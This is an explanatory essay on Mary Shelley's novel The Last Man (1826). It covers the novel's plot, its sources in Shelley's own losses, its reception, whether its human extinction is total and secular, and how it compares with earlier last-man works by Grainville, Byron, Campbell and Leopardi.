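# Mary Shelley's The Last Man (1826) and the history of the idea of human extinction

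## What happens in The Last Man, and how did Shelley come to write it?

*The Last Man* is a novel by Mary Shelley, who also wrote *Frankenstein*. Henry Colburn published it in London in three volumes in 1826. A plague spreads across the world in the 2090s, and by 2100 the narrator knows of nobody else alive. Historians of the idea of human extinction cite the book as an early depiction of it, sometimes as the first with no God directing it. Writers on existential risk also mention the book. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002.

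Human extinction is the end of the human species, with no survivors able to continue it. An apocalypse is an end of the world that reveals a divine purpose, usually through judgment and renewal. A writer can describe extinction without apocalypse, and much of the later interest in the novel concerns how far Shelley did so.

### The cave and the leaves

In the novel's introduction, an unnamed narrator visits Naples in 1818 and crosses the bay with a companion on 8 December. In the cave of the Cumaean Sibyl, an ancient prophetess, they find leaves covered with writing. The narrator deciphers the fragments and pieces them together into a continuous history. This history is the account of Lionel Verney, an Englishman of the late twenty-first century, who writes after everyone he knew has died.

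This Sibylline frame gets Shelley around the problem that a last man has no readers. In The Keats-Shelley Blog's *Mary Shelley's The Last Man* (2026), the critic Elisabetta Marino notes that Verney addresses a posterity that will probably never exist. The public of 1826 can read his memoir because it is also an ancient prophecy. The frame also makes the record less certain. On Marino's account, we have only what the decipherer understood from fragments, and the future they describe might still turn out differently.

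### England before the plague

Verney begins his story in 2073, when the last king of England abdicates and the country becomes a republic under an elected Lord Protector. The orphan of a nobleman who gambled away his position at court, Verney grows up half wild in Cumberland, poaching and resenting the royal family. The king's son, Adrian, Earl of Windsor, wins him over and introduces him to books and philosophy. Adrian's mother wants him to be king, but he prefers the republic.

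Most of the first volume concerns marriages and politics. Verney marries Adrian's sister Idris. His own sister, Perdita, marries Lord Raymond, a soldier famous for fighting for the Greeks against the Turks. Raymond gives up a scheme to make himself king so that he can marry her. He wins election as Lord Protector, but Perdita discovers his secret visits to a Greek princess, Evadne, and the couple separate. He resigns and goes back to the war.

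### Constantinople and the spread of the plague

In the Romantic Circles online edition of *The Last Man*, the disease first appears on the Nile early in June 2092. It soon reaches Constantinople, where nobody takes much notice because the city has plague every year. Raymond is leading a Greek army in a siege of the city. The garrison stops firing, and a captured Turkish soldier explains that his comrades are fleeing the pestilence and that the Greeks are welcome to the city. Raymond orders his men in, but they refuse, and during the night the army breaks up and goes home. He rides through the gate alone, explosions wreck the city, and Verney later finds his body crushed by falling masonry. Perdita wants to stay by Raymond's tomb, but Verney drugs her and carries her aboard a ship for England, and she drowns herself on the voyage.

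At Portsmouth, Verney hears of an American ship that drifted in with one man aboard. The man died on the beach, and plague was rumoured to be the cause. Marino says the disease reaches England from America, presumably because of this episode. Shelley is less definite. The man is buried deep in the sand, Verney reports no outbreak, and when plague later appears in London, he names no source.

Over the following seasons the plague spreads through Thrace and Macedonia to Athens, and across Asia and the Americas. The English go on arguing about hereditary titles, and Verney remarks that they talk of Thrace and Macedonia as they would of "a lunar territory". Their confidence rests partly on medical theory. Verney reports it as proved that the plague is not contagious in the way scarlet fever is. People call it an "epidemic" and suspect the air, though nobody has settled how it arises, and Verney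 later assures his guests at Windsor that it will probably do little harm where the air is healthy. The English also trust in their race. In one speech, which Shelley assigns to no one, the plague may drink the blood of southerners, but "it never feasts on the pale-faced Celt". The words read as common opinion, and Olivia Murphy, writing for the University of Sydney in May 2020, takes them as the complacency of a whole population. Marino mistakenly gives them to Ryland, the popular politician who becomes Lord Protector.

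The economic damage arrives before the disease. Trade with America, India, Egypt and Greece stops, merchants and bankers fail, and refugees crowd into the country. Ryland has to drop his campaign against the aristocracy in exchange for a twelve-month tax of twenty per cent on rents. Landowners plough up their parks to grow food, though people agree not to plough up too much, since experience shows that a pestilence passes in a year or two. On 18 August news comes that the plague is in France and Italy, and the newspapers report it in a short paragraph on an obscure page.

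### England under Adrian

The plague reaches London in June 2094. (The seasons Verney describes between autumn 2092 and this date include one winter too many, so Shelley's calendar is reliable only where she states a year.) On the 20th Verney, who has heard of cases in the London hospitals, comes home to Windsor and finds a children's fair in progress for his son's birthday. Ryland arrives in terror because a servant has dropped dead while waiting on him, and he renounces his office at once. Adrian, an invalid for most of his life, offers to take it up, and persuades Ryland to stay in London for some weeks until Parliament can elect a deputy. Verney tries to put himself forward in Adrian's place, but fails. Ryland leaves for his estate and shuts himself away. Someone eventually finds him dead in a remote house, half eaten by insects, with stores of food piled around him.

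Adrian governs well, but this makes little difference to the number of deaths. Believing that fear weakens the body's resistance, he hides the signs of the disease and keeps the shops and theatres open. He helps people with somewhere to go to leave London, distributes relief and visits the hospitals daily. In the countryside, Verney looks in each village for the person the others already trust, such as Martha, an old soldier's widow at Little Marlow who has recovered from plague once. These measures prevent panic and hunger but cannot cure anyone. Verney says that everyone who catches the new plague dies, though not everyone catches it. Verney also plans to turn Windsor Castle into a refuge from which the species could continue, reasoning that somebody must survive and that it might as well be his family, but the plague gets into the castle too.

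The disease wears the population down by returning each summer after frost halts it. In the first winter the frost does not come until February and lasts only three days, and by May people are dying again. By October, half of England is desolate. A hard frost on the 18th gives the survivors some hope and strengthens their wish to be among those spared. Verney reports more desertions after this date, and even murders within families.

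Around 1 November several hundred survivors from North America land in Ireland and begin living off the abandoned houses and stores. They quarrel with the Irish, many of whom then join them, and the growing crowd crosses to England, burning and killing as it moves towards London. Adrian meets it north of the city with what is left of the army. Fighting has begun when he rides between the lines. About fifty men lie dead or dying, and he kneels to bandage one, who dies in his arms. Both sides throw down their weapons. Adrian settles most of the invaders in empty southern villages and tells Verney that the next summer will decide the fate of the human race.

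### The emigration and the last four

Verney opens the third volume by listing the storms and earthquakes that ought to announce the last days of man, then says that none of them occurred. The plague kills only people, so the spring is lovely, crops come up that nobody will harvest, and cattle wander through the gardens. By then, in the Romantic Circles text, London has no more than a thousand inhabitants, most of them country people who have come for a change of scene, and elsewhere "man existed by twos and threes".

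In the autumn of 2096 the remaining English gather in London and decide to leave England. A northern country needs the labour of vast numbers of people to make it habitable, and the few who are left cannot face another winter of cutting wood and hauling water. They also hope that some part of the world has escaped infection.

Idris, worn out by years of fear for her children, dies in a snowstorm before the party reaches Dover. In France, the emigrants who crossed earlier have split into factions. One faction, in Paris, follows an impostor who promises that believers will not catch the plague and who hides the deaths among them. When a follower exposes him, the impostor kills himself, and his people rejoin Adrian at Versailles. The company then heads for Switzerland, hoping that a colder summer will protect them. At Geneva, as The Keats-Shelley Blog recounts, the travellers hear music from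 Haydn's *Creation* and take it for a good omen. Verney and Adrian trace the sound to a young woman dying of plague, who is playing to comfort her blind father.

Four people survive the journey: Verney, Adrian, Verney's small son Evelyn, and Clara, the daughter of Raymond and Perdita. They pass some fairly happy seasons in Switzerland and northern Italy. Then Evelyn dies of typhus, not plague. Adrian and Clara drown when a storm wrecks their boat on the way from Venice to Greece, leaving Verney alone.

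Verney swims ashore at Ravenna and walks to Rome, picking up a sheepdog on the road. He waits there for a year, but nobody comes. The book ends in 2100, when he leaves his manuscript behind and sets off by boat to look for other survivors.

### Shelley's losses and her sources

Mary Shelley had outlived many of the people closest to her. Her husband, the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, drowned in 1822 when his boat sank in a storm. Their friend Lord Byron died in Greece in April 1824, during the war of independence. Only one of her children was still living. On 14 May 1824 she wrote in her journal that she could well describe the last man's feelings, being herself "the last relic of a beloved race, my companions, extinct before me".

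She put these people into the novel. Adrian, the gentle idealist who drowns, is Percy Shelley. Raymond, who is vain and brave and dies for Greece, is Byron. Verney is largely Mary Shelley. Her father-in-law, Sir Timothy Shelley, had forbidden her to publish a life of her husband, but fiction gave her another way to commemorate him. Murphy also identifies Mary's stepsister, Claire Clairmont, as a model for one of the characters, but mistakenly counts Clairmont, who lived until 1879, among the dead.

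Shelley's grief explains the isolation in the book better than it explains the plague, for which she could draw on recent events. As Murphy points out, the first known cholera pandemic ran from 1817 to 1824, spreading through India and across Asia before it stopped in the Middle East. English readers in those years could follow a lethal disease as it moved west and then learn that it had stopped short of Europe, whereas Shelley imagined one that kept spreading.

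Shelley also drew on books. Verney has read Daniel Defoe on the plague of London and *Arthur Mervyn*, Charles Brockden Brown's American novel of yellow fever, and he refers anyone who wants details of death-carts and pest-houses to earlier writers. Merrival, an astronomer, promises the Windsor party that in a hundred thousand years the earth's axis will shift and bring universal spring. In a footnote, Shelley credits an 1822 essay by Mackey, a Norwich shoemaker. Merrival is still calculating the state of mankind six thousand years ahead as the plague approaches his family. When his wife and children die, he breaks down, and he dies at their graves.

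### Publication and readers

The title page of the first edition of *The Last Man* identifies Shelley only as "the Author of Frankenstein". It gives the year 1826 but no month, which may be why accounts of the publication date differ. The usual date is 23 January. An online copy on the Anarchist Library site gives February 1826, without a day or any supporting evidence. January is better supported, and the difference doesn't affect the rest of the book's history.

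The reviews were the worst of her career. Critics called the novel "sickening" and its author's imagination "diseased", and objected to its "stupid cruelties". The timing was partly to blame, because poems, tales and pictures about the last surviving human had been in fashion for two decades. University of Sydney researcher Murphy argues that the subject had become a cliché by 1826. Shelley promised her publisher something more popular next time, though she later named *The Last Man* among her favourites of her own books. A Paris edition came out in 1826 and a pirated American one in 1833. No publisher issued the novel again until the University of Nebraska Press did in 1965.

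Covid-19 brought the novel new readers. Murphy wrote in the first months of the pandemic that readers in 2020 could learn more from it than from *Frankenstein*, and she singled out the scenes in which the English worry about trade while people in other countries are dying. The University of Notre Dame in Indiana scheduled the Keats-Shelley Association of America's *2026 Curran Symposium* for 24 and 25 September 2026 to mark the novel's bicentenary. The political scientist Eileen M. Hunt and the literary scholar Yasmin Solomonescu hosted the symposium, whose theme was imagining the future after environmental disaster.

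The book's length remains an obstacle. In K-SAA's *Omar F. Miranda on Teaching and Abridging Mary Shelley's The Last Man*, Miranda, who teaches English at the University of San Francisco, says he used to assign the full novel and now assigns his own abridgement. He reports that his students get most excited when they begin to recognise the Shelleys and Byron among the characters.

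## Is the end in the novel total, and is it secular?

By the end of the book Verney believes he is the only person alive, but he has no way to check. Since leaving England he has seen only the countries on the way to Rome, and what he knows of the rest comes from reports that stopped years earlier. He can at least make an inference about Italy, because the plague reached its towns before it reached England. He thinks it probable that nobody was left between Calabria and the Alps by the previous summer.

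### Verney's search

Verney still searches for survivors. In the final chapter, in the Standard Ebooks text, he spends three days going from house to house in Ravenna, ringing bells and listening. In a cottage on the road he finds a table set for a meal and almost believes somebody lives there, until he sees the mouldy bread and the ants. At Forlì he dresses carefully so as not to frighten any survivor he meets, and takes white paint from a shop to leave notices in the towns he passes through. They announce in three languages that Verney, "the last of the race of Englishmen", is living in Rome. The wording is more cautious than the book's title, because he claims only that the other English are dead. He would have no reason to leave the notices if he were sure that everyone else was dead too.

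He then waits in Rome for a year. Most of his notices are in small towns, but he reasons that anyone left alone in an empty country would go to Rome, as he did. Nobody comes, and he decides that "None will ever come." On what he calculates to be New Year's Day, he climbs St Peter's and carves "2100, last year of the world" on its highest stone.

Even so, Verney does not entirely give up hope. As he begins his memoir, he wonders whether "the children of a saved pair of lovers" might one day repeople the earth from some place he cannot reach, and come to Rome to find out who built it. He reasons that the coasts are the most likely place to find a survivor, because anyone inland would keep walking until the sea stopped him. He imagines sailing round the Mediterranean and then down Africa to the Indian Ocean. He calls these plans "wild dreams", and admits that his new hope is as delusive as the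 one he has just abandoned.

The plot supports that hope a little more than Verney does. He has said that everyone who catches the new plague dies, yet he catches it from a dying man and recovers. Kate Rigby, in *Spreading Pestilence*, a chapter on the novel and the history of epidemics, observes that he is almost the only character who recovers. If one man can, somebody in another country might have done so too. The plague also ends while four people are still alive, and one of them, Clara, might in time have had children. Typhus and a storm at sea kill Verney's three companions. Ordinary bad luck of this kind can end any population of four, and another small group elsewhere might have escaped it.

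### Extinction or near-extinction

A single survivor cannot continue the species, so Verney's survival does not prevent human extinction. If he is right that no one else is alive, extinction became inevitable when Clara drowned, though he may live for decades. Biologists call a species in this position functionally extinct.

The critic Barbara Johnson raised the same problem as a question about words. Albernaz's *Without Task* quotes a passage in which she asks whether the end of man would take place "before or after the death of the last man". Johnson is interested in whether "man" still means anything once nobody is left to say "we". If we take her question to be about the species, the end plainly comes before the last death.

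This is why careful readers describe the same ending in different terms. *A literary human extinction scenario* (Tonn and Tonn, 2009) treats the outcome as extinction in its title and describes the destruction of the human race in its abstract. Rigby prefers "virtual extinction" and calls Verney "perhaps" the lone survivor. Penn Press's description of Eileen Hunt's *The First Last Man* (2024) uses "near-extinction". Hunt's 2022 article in the *Review of International Studies* also uses that term, and says that the plague "appears to leave one lone human survivor".

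"Near-extinction" is literally true, since Verney is alive when the book closes, but the word can suggest that humanity recovers, and nothing in the novel shows that. Hunt also chooses it because she places Shelley at the start of a hopeful tradition of writing about disaster and objects to the idea that an apocalypse is an absolute end with nothing after it. Verney's refusal to stop looking for other survivors in the last chapter gives her reading some support, but he doesn't find any. "Extinction" better describes what Verney believes has happened, though he could be wrong.

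### A plague without a judgment

Verney never finds out what causes the plague. In a passage that History News Network reprints, he admits that "the grand question was still unsettled" of how the epidemic arose and grew. Nobody in a position to know attributes the disease to God, and it does not single out the wicked. Adrian's goodness protects none of the people he looks after. No judgment follows the deaths, and no better world replaces the old one.

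Religion does little for the characters either. Elisabetta Marino, on The Keats-Shelley Blog, points out that the only preacher in the story is the impostor who promises his followers immunity. She goes too far in adding that nobody prays to a distant God. When panic spreads across Asia in the second volume, men fill the mosques to pray and women take offerings to the tombs in the hope of preserving the living, but the plague continues.

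Shelley refuses an apocalypse most deliberately at the opening of the third volume. In Colburn's 1826 edition, Verney asks his readers whether they hear the tempest and feel the earth open, then tells them that "none of these things accompanied our fall!" The air is mild and the sea is flat. He describes the disease with lines from the Greek poet Hesiod, in which illnesses wander among mortals in silence because Zeus has denied them a voice. A god is still in the background, but he gives no warning.

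Verney then quotes the psalm in which God gives man dominion over creation, adds "Once it was so", and tells man to "give up all claim to your inheritance". Some pages later he compares the survivor to Adam and Eve, driven out of Paradise with the whole earth before them. This recalls the end of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, but Verney's survivor lacks the companion and the guidance of Providence that Adam and Eve have there.

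### The earth without people

In Shelley's novel only humans die out and other species survive, whereas in a biblical last day the world itself ends. In England the ploughman lies dead beside his plough and the horses have wandered off. The poultry, no longer fed, have turned wild, ewes give birth in flower gardens, and a cow has settled into "the hall of pleasure". These scenes contradict Verney's phrase in the same pages, "the last throes of time-worn nature", which suggests that the earth is dying along with the people.

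Verney concedes that the earth is unchanged on a hill near Spoleto, twenty-five days after the shipwreck. With his face hidden in his hands, he hears birds and crickets, then looks up to see an untended herd of cattle going down to drink. "Yes, this is the earth", he says, and he finds "no change" and "no ruin" in it. He is tempted to curse every creature that dares to enjoy itself while he suffers. Then he resolves to be glad for the animals and holds out some grass to a family of goats. The male charges him. Verney picks up a rock big enough to kill it, but loses heart and throws it wide.

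Rome, which Verney chooses because people built it, is filling with animals as well. Sheep graze on the Palatine Hill and a buffalo walks down the Sacred Way. In winter, animals from the surrounding plain move into the empty houses. The dog that joins him had still been guarding a dead shepherd's flock, driving back strays and keeping off intruders. So the inscription on St Peter's is wrong if we take it literally, because the seasons continue, though 2100 may be the last year that anyone counts.

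Rigby thinks the book was so disturbing because the plague cuts people out of creation and lets the rest flourish, which she compares to surgery. The survival of the rest of creation also bears on whether the end is secular. In an apocalypse, the world usually exists for the sake of the human story and has to end when that story does, but in Shelley's novel it gets on well enough without us.

### God, Necessity and the black sun

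Verney remains a believer. In Rome he calls himself the servant of necessity, which he defines as "the visible laws of the invisible God". This God works through the order of nature and does not obviously interrupt it. The idea is close to Percy Shelley's *Queen Mab*, which addresses Necessity as the mother of the world. But Verney sees more than natural law in his survival. He says Fate gave him life when the plague had already seized him, pulled him out of the sea, and "by such miracles" bought him for her own. In the last sentence of the book, "the ever-open eye of the Supreme" watches his boat.

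Verney's reasoning is not strong. Any last survivor may well feel chosen, because he has escaped whatever killed the others, and the people who drowned beside Verney cannot draw the opposite conclusion. He also has a motive to believe in a purpose, since he says he would gladly lie down and die if he could see only a blind power at work in the empty earth. The belief keeps him alive, but that is not evidence that it is true.

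The signs in the sky are harder to explain away. In the second volume Verney repeats a report that a black sun rose in the west, covered the real sun at about midday and set in the east, which no ordinary eclipse could do. It causes the panic in Asia that sends people to the mosques and tombs, so terrified that they forget the plague and walk past the bodies in the street. Later, as the last of the English wait at Dover to cross to France, three meteors plunge into the sea and a huge wave follows. There are also floods, violent storms and freakish hot and cold spells over several years. These events are hard to reconcile with the calm opening of the third volume. Verney's denial is true of the spring he describes there, but he cannot mean it to cover the whole catastrophe.

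Rigby argues that Shelley raises these expectations to disappoint them. Some characters take the signs for the Second Coming, and readers may at first do the same, but Christ doesn't come and the weather eventually settles. Rigby links the storms to the bad summers that followed the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, which Shelley had lived through. That accounts well for the storms and the cold, but not for the black sun, which Shelley leaves unexplained. Still, neither the black sun nor the meteors lead to any revelation, so they are poor evidence of a divine plan.

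The title of the critic Morton Paley's 1989 essay, *Mary Shelley's The Last Man: Apocalypse without Millennium*, describes this mixture concisely. In the Book of Revelation, the millennium is the thousand-year reign of Christ that follows the defeat of evil. Shelley includes the destruction but not the reign. Rigby, who adopts Paley's phrase, takes it to mean that the disaster does not follow the biblical pattern, in which violence brings redemption. Paley uses "apocalypse" loosely, for a catastrophe on the biblical scale, since in the strict sense an apocalypse has to reveal a divine purpose. His phrase fits the novel well, but it establishes only that no renewal follows. It leaves open whether the end is secular, because a God who destroyed humanity and replaced it with nothing would also produce an apocalypse without a millennium.

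Lauren Cameron (2012), in *Mary Shelley's Malthusian Objections in The Last Man*, goes further. She reads the novel as a reply to the economist Thomas Malthus, who held that population tends to outgrow its food supply, and she finds in it "a blind and random nature", which is almost exactly what Verney says he cannot accept. The events support Cameron's reading, because the plague behaves like a blind force and no character discovers a purpose in it. Verney keeps his religious faith as he narrates the end, but Shelley never confirms it, so the events themselves are secular.

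### A record of 2100 in the hands of readers in 1826

The Sibylline frame complicates both answers, because it gives the readers of 1826 a memoir that Verney will not finish until 2100. The Sibyl foresaw the memoir in verses written in several languages, some of them modern.

The Sibyl lets Shelley put the memoir into readers' hands and leave nobody alive to inherit it. It would have been simpler to have somebody find the manuscript in Rome long afterwards, but that would have required survivors, so her frame fits total extinction better than the usual discovered manuscript would. The frame is less helpful to a secular reading, because the decipherer says that the story's main substance rests on truths in the leaves and on a "divine intuition" that the Sibyl had from heaven. This heaven is pagan, however. As Rigby notes, following the critic Steven Goldsmith, the Sibyl's inspiration traditionally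 came from Apollo. He supplies the information but does not judge anyone.

If the Sibyl truly saw the future, it is hard to see what her readers could do about it, since preventing the plague would make her prophecy false. The epigraph on the title page, from *Paradise Lost*, expresses a similar doubt. After the Archangel Michael shows him the Flood, Adam says that no man should seek to be told what will befall him or his children. Shelley stops the quotation there, but in Milton, Adam goes on to say that a man's "foreknowing" cannot prevent the evil, and that nobody is left to warn. Michael then shows him that Noah and his family survive, and that God promises never to drown the earth again. A reader who knew the poem could take the epigraph as a statement that prophecy is useless, or as a mistake Adam made before he had seen the end.

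Marino and Rigby both read the frame as a warning. Besides the fragments being uncertain, no archangel vouches for this prophecy, as Marino points out on The Keats-Shelley Blog. She adds that people can bring about their own ruin by believing a prophecy, as Macbeth does. Raymond does the same in the novel after Evadne, dying on the battlefield, foretells his death amid fire, war and plague. He sinks into gloom, ignores his wife, his friend and his soldiers, and rides into Constantinople alone, helping to make her words come true.

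A small oddity also supports reading the novel as a warning. Verney has read Defoe and Brockden Brown on plague, but he never mentions the 1826 novel that tells his own life story. Either everyone in the 2090s has forgotten it, or nobody in his world published it. If nobody did, the world of its 1826 readers has already diverged from the one the leaves describe. Shelley may not have noticed the problem, though, so this is weak evidence.

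Verney narrates the end as a past event that cannot be altered, but Shelley's readers receive his account as a reconstructed prophecy of uncertain accuracy and are free to treat it as a warning. How they should act on that warning is less obvious, because nobody in the novel finds a way to stop the disease. Marino and Rigby therefore look for the lesson in how people behaved before it arrived.

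## Was it the first story of human extinction?

Other writers had imagined both a last man and the death of the species before Shelley's novel appeared in 1826. People who call the novel a first usually qualify the claim, saying it was the first novel on the subject, the first secular account, the first in which the rest of nature survives, or the first with a worldwide plague. Some of these claims are sound, but others are hard to reconcile with a poem Byron published in 1816.

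### The idea of extinction before 1826

Naturalists first had to accept that any species could die out. John Ray, for example, supposed that unfamiliar fossils belonged to species still living in some unexplored part of the world (podcast summary, Hear This Idea, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*). In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) credit the French zoologist Georges Cuvier with overcoming resistance to the idea of extinction. He showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which were so large that explorers could hardly have overlooked living ones.

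Cuvier's proof concerned animals, and Beard and Torres add that many people went on thinking of humans as separate from nature until Darwin. Even so, some French writers had considered human extinction before Cuvier began his work. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, lists several of them in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020). According to his timeline, Montesquieu wrote in 1721 of humanity dying out through infertility. In 1755 the naturalist Georges Buffon wondered which animals would inherit the earth after us, and in 1778 he used experiments to calculate how long the planet would stay habitable. In the 1770s the philosopher Baron d'Holbach imagined the earth itself being destroyed while the rest of the universe continued. He doubted that people like us lived on other planets, so he concluded that the species would disappear for good.

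Some people who talked about human extinction meant a temporary one. In a 2019 article for The Conversation, Moynihan tells how a fellow guest at a dinner party in the 1760s asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct. Diderot said yes, but added that after several million years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would evolve again. Because he expected humans to return, he was not predicting extinction in the sense that matters here.

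Moynihan also quotes a private note that the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge made in 1811. Coleridge pictures the earth rolling on after a comet has scorched it, with "cities men-less, channels riverless, five mile deep". Without rivers, deer would fare no better than people. The note stayed in his notebook, so it could not have influenced the fashion for last men.

In 1816, when dust from the Tambora eruption was dimming the sun, a newspaper listed several ways humanity might end, including global cooling, rising seas and fire. "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!" it concluded. Shelley's father, the political philosopher William Godwin, had asked in 1798 whether the species would "continue forever", and observed that some of the deepest thinkers had lately begun to worry about its extinction.

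### Grainville, Byron and Campbell

The first known story of a last man is Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *Le Dernier Homme*, published in French in 1805 and in English translation in 1806. In Redford's (2014) summary, the human race loses the ability to reproduce and dwindles until only one fertile man and one fertile woman remain, named Omegarus and Syderia in the English version. They plan to have children, but Omegarus then has a vision of the degenerate race that would descend from them. He realises that God intends humanity to die out, and he leaves Syderia. The world ends violently soon afterwards.

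The extinction in Grainville's book is religious, though a reader who knew only that it involves infertility might take it for a natural one. Spirits interfere in human affairs throughout, and the species still has a chance of survival when Omegarus gives it up out of obedience. Todeschini (2025), in *The World Was All Before Them*, places Grainville's extinction in an "allegorical and theological framework" and contrasts it with Shelley's secular one.

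Byron's "Darkness", an 82-line poem written in 1816, has no such framework. Redford calls it the first last-man text written in English. The sun goes out without explanation, and people burn their houses and then the forests for light. They fight over food and eat one another. The last two inhabitants of a great city, two enemies, meet beside the embers of an altar, see each other's faces and die of horror. Nobody judges them or offers them another life. Byron's extinction is more complete than Shelley's, because his world ends up "manless, lifeless", while Verney is still alive at the end of her book.

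In the poem, everything else dies too. One dog guards its master's corpse from birds and starving people, then dies beside it. In *The Last Man*, the sheepdog that joins Verney is healthy and its flock is alive.

Thomas Campbell published his poem "The Last Man" in the *New Monthly Magazine* in 1823, though Basdeo's *A History of the End of the World* (2021) dates it to 1825. The sun is failing here too, and the skeletons of people killed by war, plague and famine lie around. But Campbell's last man is calm. He addresses the dying sun and defies the darkening universe to "quench his Immortality, / Or shake his trust in God". He expects his soul to return to its maker and so to outlive the species.

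Readers in the 1820s already argued about who had thought of the subject first. Todeschini reports that critics accused Campbell of plagiarism and called his poem a pale imitation of Byron's, and that Campbell defended its originality. She thinks a shared mood explains the two poems better than copying does.

| Work | Cause of the end | Role of God | Rest of nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainville, *Le Dernier Homme* (1805) | Infertility, then the last man's refusal to have children | Intends it | Perishes with the world |
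| Byron, "Darkness" (1816) | The sun goes out | None | Dies too |
| Campbell, "The Last Man" (1823) | War, plague and famine under a failing sun | Sustains the last man, who expects immortality | Dying |
| Shelley, *The Last Man* (1826) | Plague, then typhus and a shipwreck | The narrator believes in him, but no judgment follows | Flourishes |

Several other writers and artists took up the subject of the last man at about the same time as Shelley. Thomas Lovell Beddoes left a play unfinished, and in 1826 Thomas Hood wrote a comic ballad, John Martin made a painting and *Blackwood's Magazine* printed an anonymous fragment. Cameron also lists *The Last of the Mohicans*, by James Fenimore Cooper, and *The Last of the Lairds*, by John Galt, which belong to the same fashion for last survivors, but humanity does not die out in either novel.

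### The first novel of extinction

In his article for The Conversation, Moynihan calls Shelley's book "the first full-length novel on human extinction". This is hard to reconcile with his own timeline from a year later, in which Grainville "writes first fiction on 'The Last Man'". The people in Grainville's book do die out, and Redford and Cameron both call it a novel.

There are two ways to defend the claim. One is to stress "full-length", since Shelley's three volumes are longer than Grainville's book, which Todeschini describes at one point as a prose poem. But length seems a poor reason to rule out a whole book on the subject. The better defence uses Moynihan's own definitions. In the 2019 article he treats apocalypse and extinction as "utterly different, even contradictory", because an apocalypse reveals a moral meaning and extinction reveals nothing. If God's intention makes Grainville's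 ending an apocalypse, Shelley's novel can be the first about extinction in this sense. Moynihan doesn't make this argument himself, and he doesn't mention Grainville in the article. The argument also requires extinction to be secular by definition. If extinction means the permanent end of the species from any cause, Grainville's book came first, by 21 years.

Beard and Torres write that Shelley's novel "was not the first of its kind" and trace the last-man genre to Grainville. They are right about the genre, but they make the point while discussing extinction "in a naturalistic sense", and they say only that Grainville's population dwindles because of infertility. A reader who relied on their summary would conclude that Grainville had written a secular extinction story before Shelley, but in his book God wills humanity's extinction.

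### The first secular account

The claim that Shelley wrote the first secular story of humanity's end comes mainly from people who study or collect literature. Cameron, the most careful of them, calls the book "the first apocalyptic novel written in English", which allows for Grainville's French one, and "perhaps the first secular account representing a future destruction of all humankind". A short catalogue note, Temporary Culture's *Mary Shelley. The Last Man. 1826*, calls it "the first secular apocalypse", without the "perhaps". Like Paley's title, the note uses "apocalypse" loosely, but the meaning is clear.

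Byron's "Darkness" is a problem for both. Published ten years before the novel, it describes the destruction of all humankind with no God directing it. Cameron includes the poem among the works of the last-man fashion. Her claim is still defensible if "account" means a sustained narrative that follows a society's collapse over several years, which Byron's 82-line poem is not. One could also argue that the poem isn't fully secular because it borrows so much from biblical pictures of the last days. But Shelley borrows from them as well, and her narrator is a believer, so a test strict enough to exclude the poem would probably exclude her novel too.

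The best-known scholarly version of the claim comes from the historian W. Warren Wagar. For *Terminal Visions* (1982) he read more than 300 fictions about the end of the world, which he studied as "a creative act of the secular imagination" rather than a retelling of the Bible. Watson, in *Doomsday--And Beyond*, a review of the book, reports that for Wagar such fantasies have their "first full embodiment" in the secular eschatology of Shelley's novel. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the last things, such as death and judgment, so a secular eschatology is an account of the last things without the theology. The phrase "first full embodiment" is Watson's, but "secular eschatologies" is Wagar's term, from the subtitle of his 1982 essay *World's End*.

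The word "full" makes this version better than the catalogue note, because it allows for earlier, partial treatments, and "Darkness" fits that description well. Still, Watson's main complaint weakens Wagar's authority on the point, because Wagar skips the period in which any rival to the novel would have to appear. Wagar says that religious thinking gave way to secular thinking between the middle of the seventeenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, but that he has no room to discuss the change. Watson asks why anyone would write a history of doomsday up to Mary Shelley and leave out "the crucial 200 years".

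So The Last Man is the earliest of the novels these critics discuss to depict a secular human extinction, but Byron's poem did so earlier.

### The first in which nature survives

In his 2020 timeline, Moynihan makes the more exact claim that the novel is the "first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe" in which "nonhuman ecosystems continue after demise of humanity". "Existential catastrophe" here means the extinction itself, not the risk of it.

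In *The Last Man* humanity dies out and nature survives, whereas the novel's three best-known predecessors doom nature too. Grainville destroys the world, Byron kills every living thing, and Campbell's earth is dying along with the sun. The critic Kari Lokke, whom Todeschini quotes, says that in most nineteenth-century versions of the theme, cosmic or divine forces destroy the earth as well, whereas Shelley's humanity dies amid a "vigorous and blooming nature". In *A Woman Out of Time*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit writes that Christian theology has no part in the novel's extinction and that "all the rest of life goes on blooming without us".

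The idea of human extinction is older than the novel. Buffon asked in 1755 which animals would come after us, so he had already imagined an earth with animals and no people. But he was speculating in a work of natural history, and Moynihan reasonably expects more of a "proper depiction", such as the cattle that Verney sees going down to drink.

The most serious rival to *The Last Man* is a short comic dialogue by the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi, in which a goblin tells a gnome that the human race has died out. The causes are secular, including war, drowning at sea and idleness. In the passage that Hear This Idea quotes, the earth does not notice the loss, and the rivers "aren't tired of flowing". No human is left to observe the scene, so the dialogue shows a world after humanity more strictly than Shelley's novel does.

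Leopardi wrote the dialogue in March 1824, some weeks before the news of Byron's death reached England and Shelley began her novel. He did not publish it until 1827, in his *Operette morali*, a year after *The Last Man* appeared, so Shelley could not have seen it. Moynihan's claim still holds if "first" refers to publication, as it usually does in literary history, but it would be safer to call hers the first extended depiction to be published.

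### The first worldwide plague

The claim that *The Last Man* was the first pandemic story is easier to defend. SF Encyclopedia's *Pandemic* entry calls it "probably" the "first full and significant example" in fiction. The entry sets demanding conditions for a pandemic story, though a story has to meet only some of them. The disease should be new, start in one place and reach the whole planet, with no defence against it until somebody finds one, and the world should not return to normal afterwards. Shelley's novel meets nearly all of these conditions. Another entry, *End of the World*, repeats the claim with a verb missing ("which be the first fiction to describe a genuine planetary Pandemic"), so it is unclear how sure the editors are.

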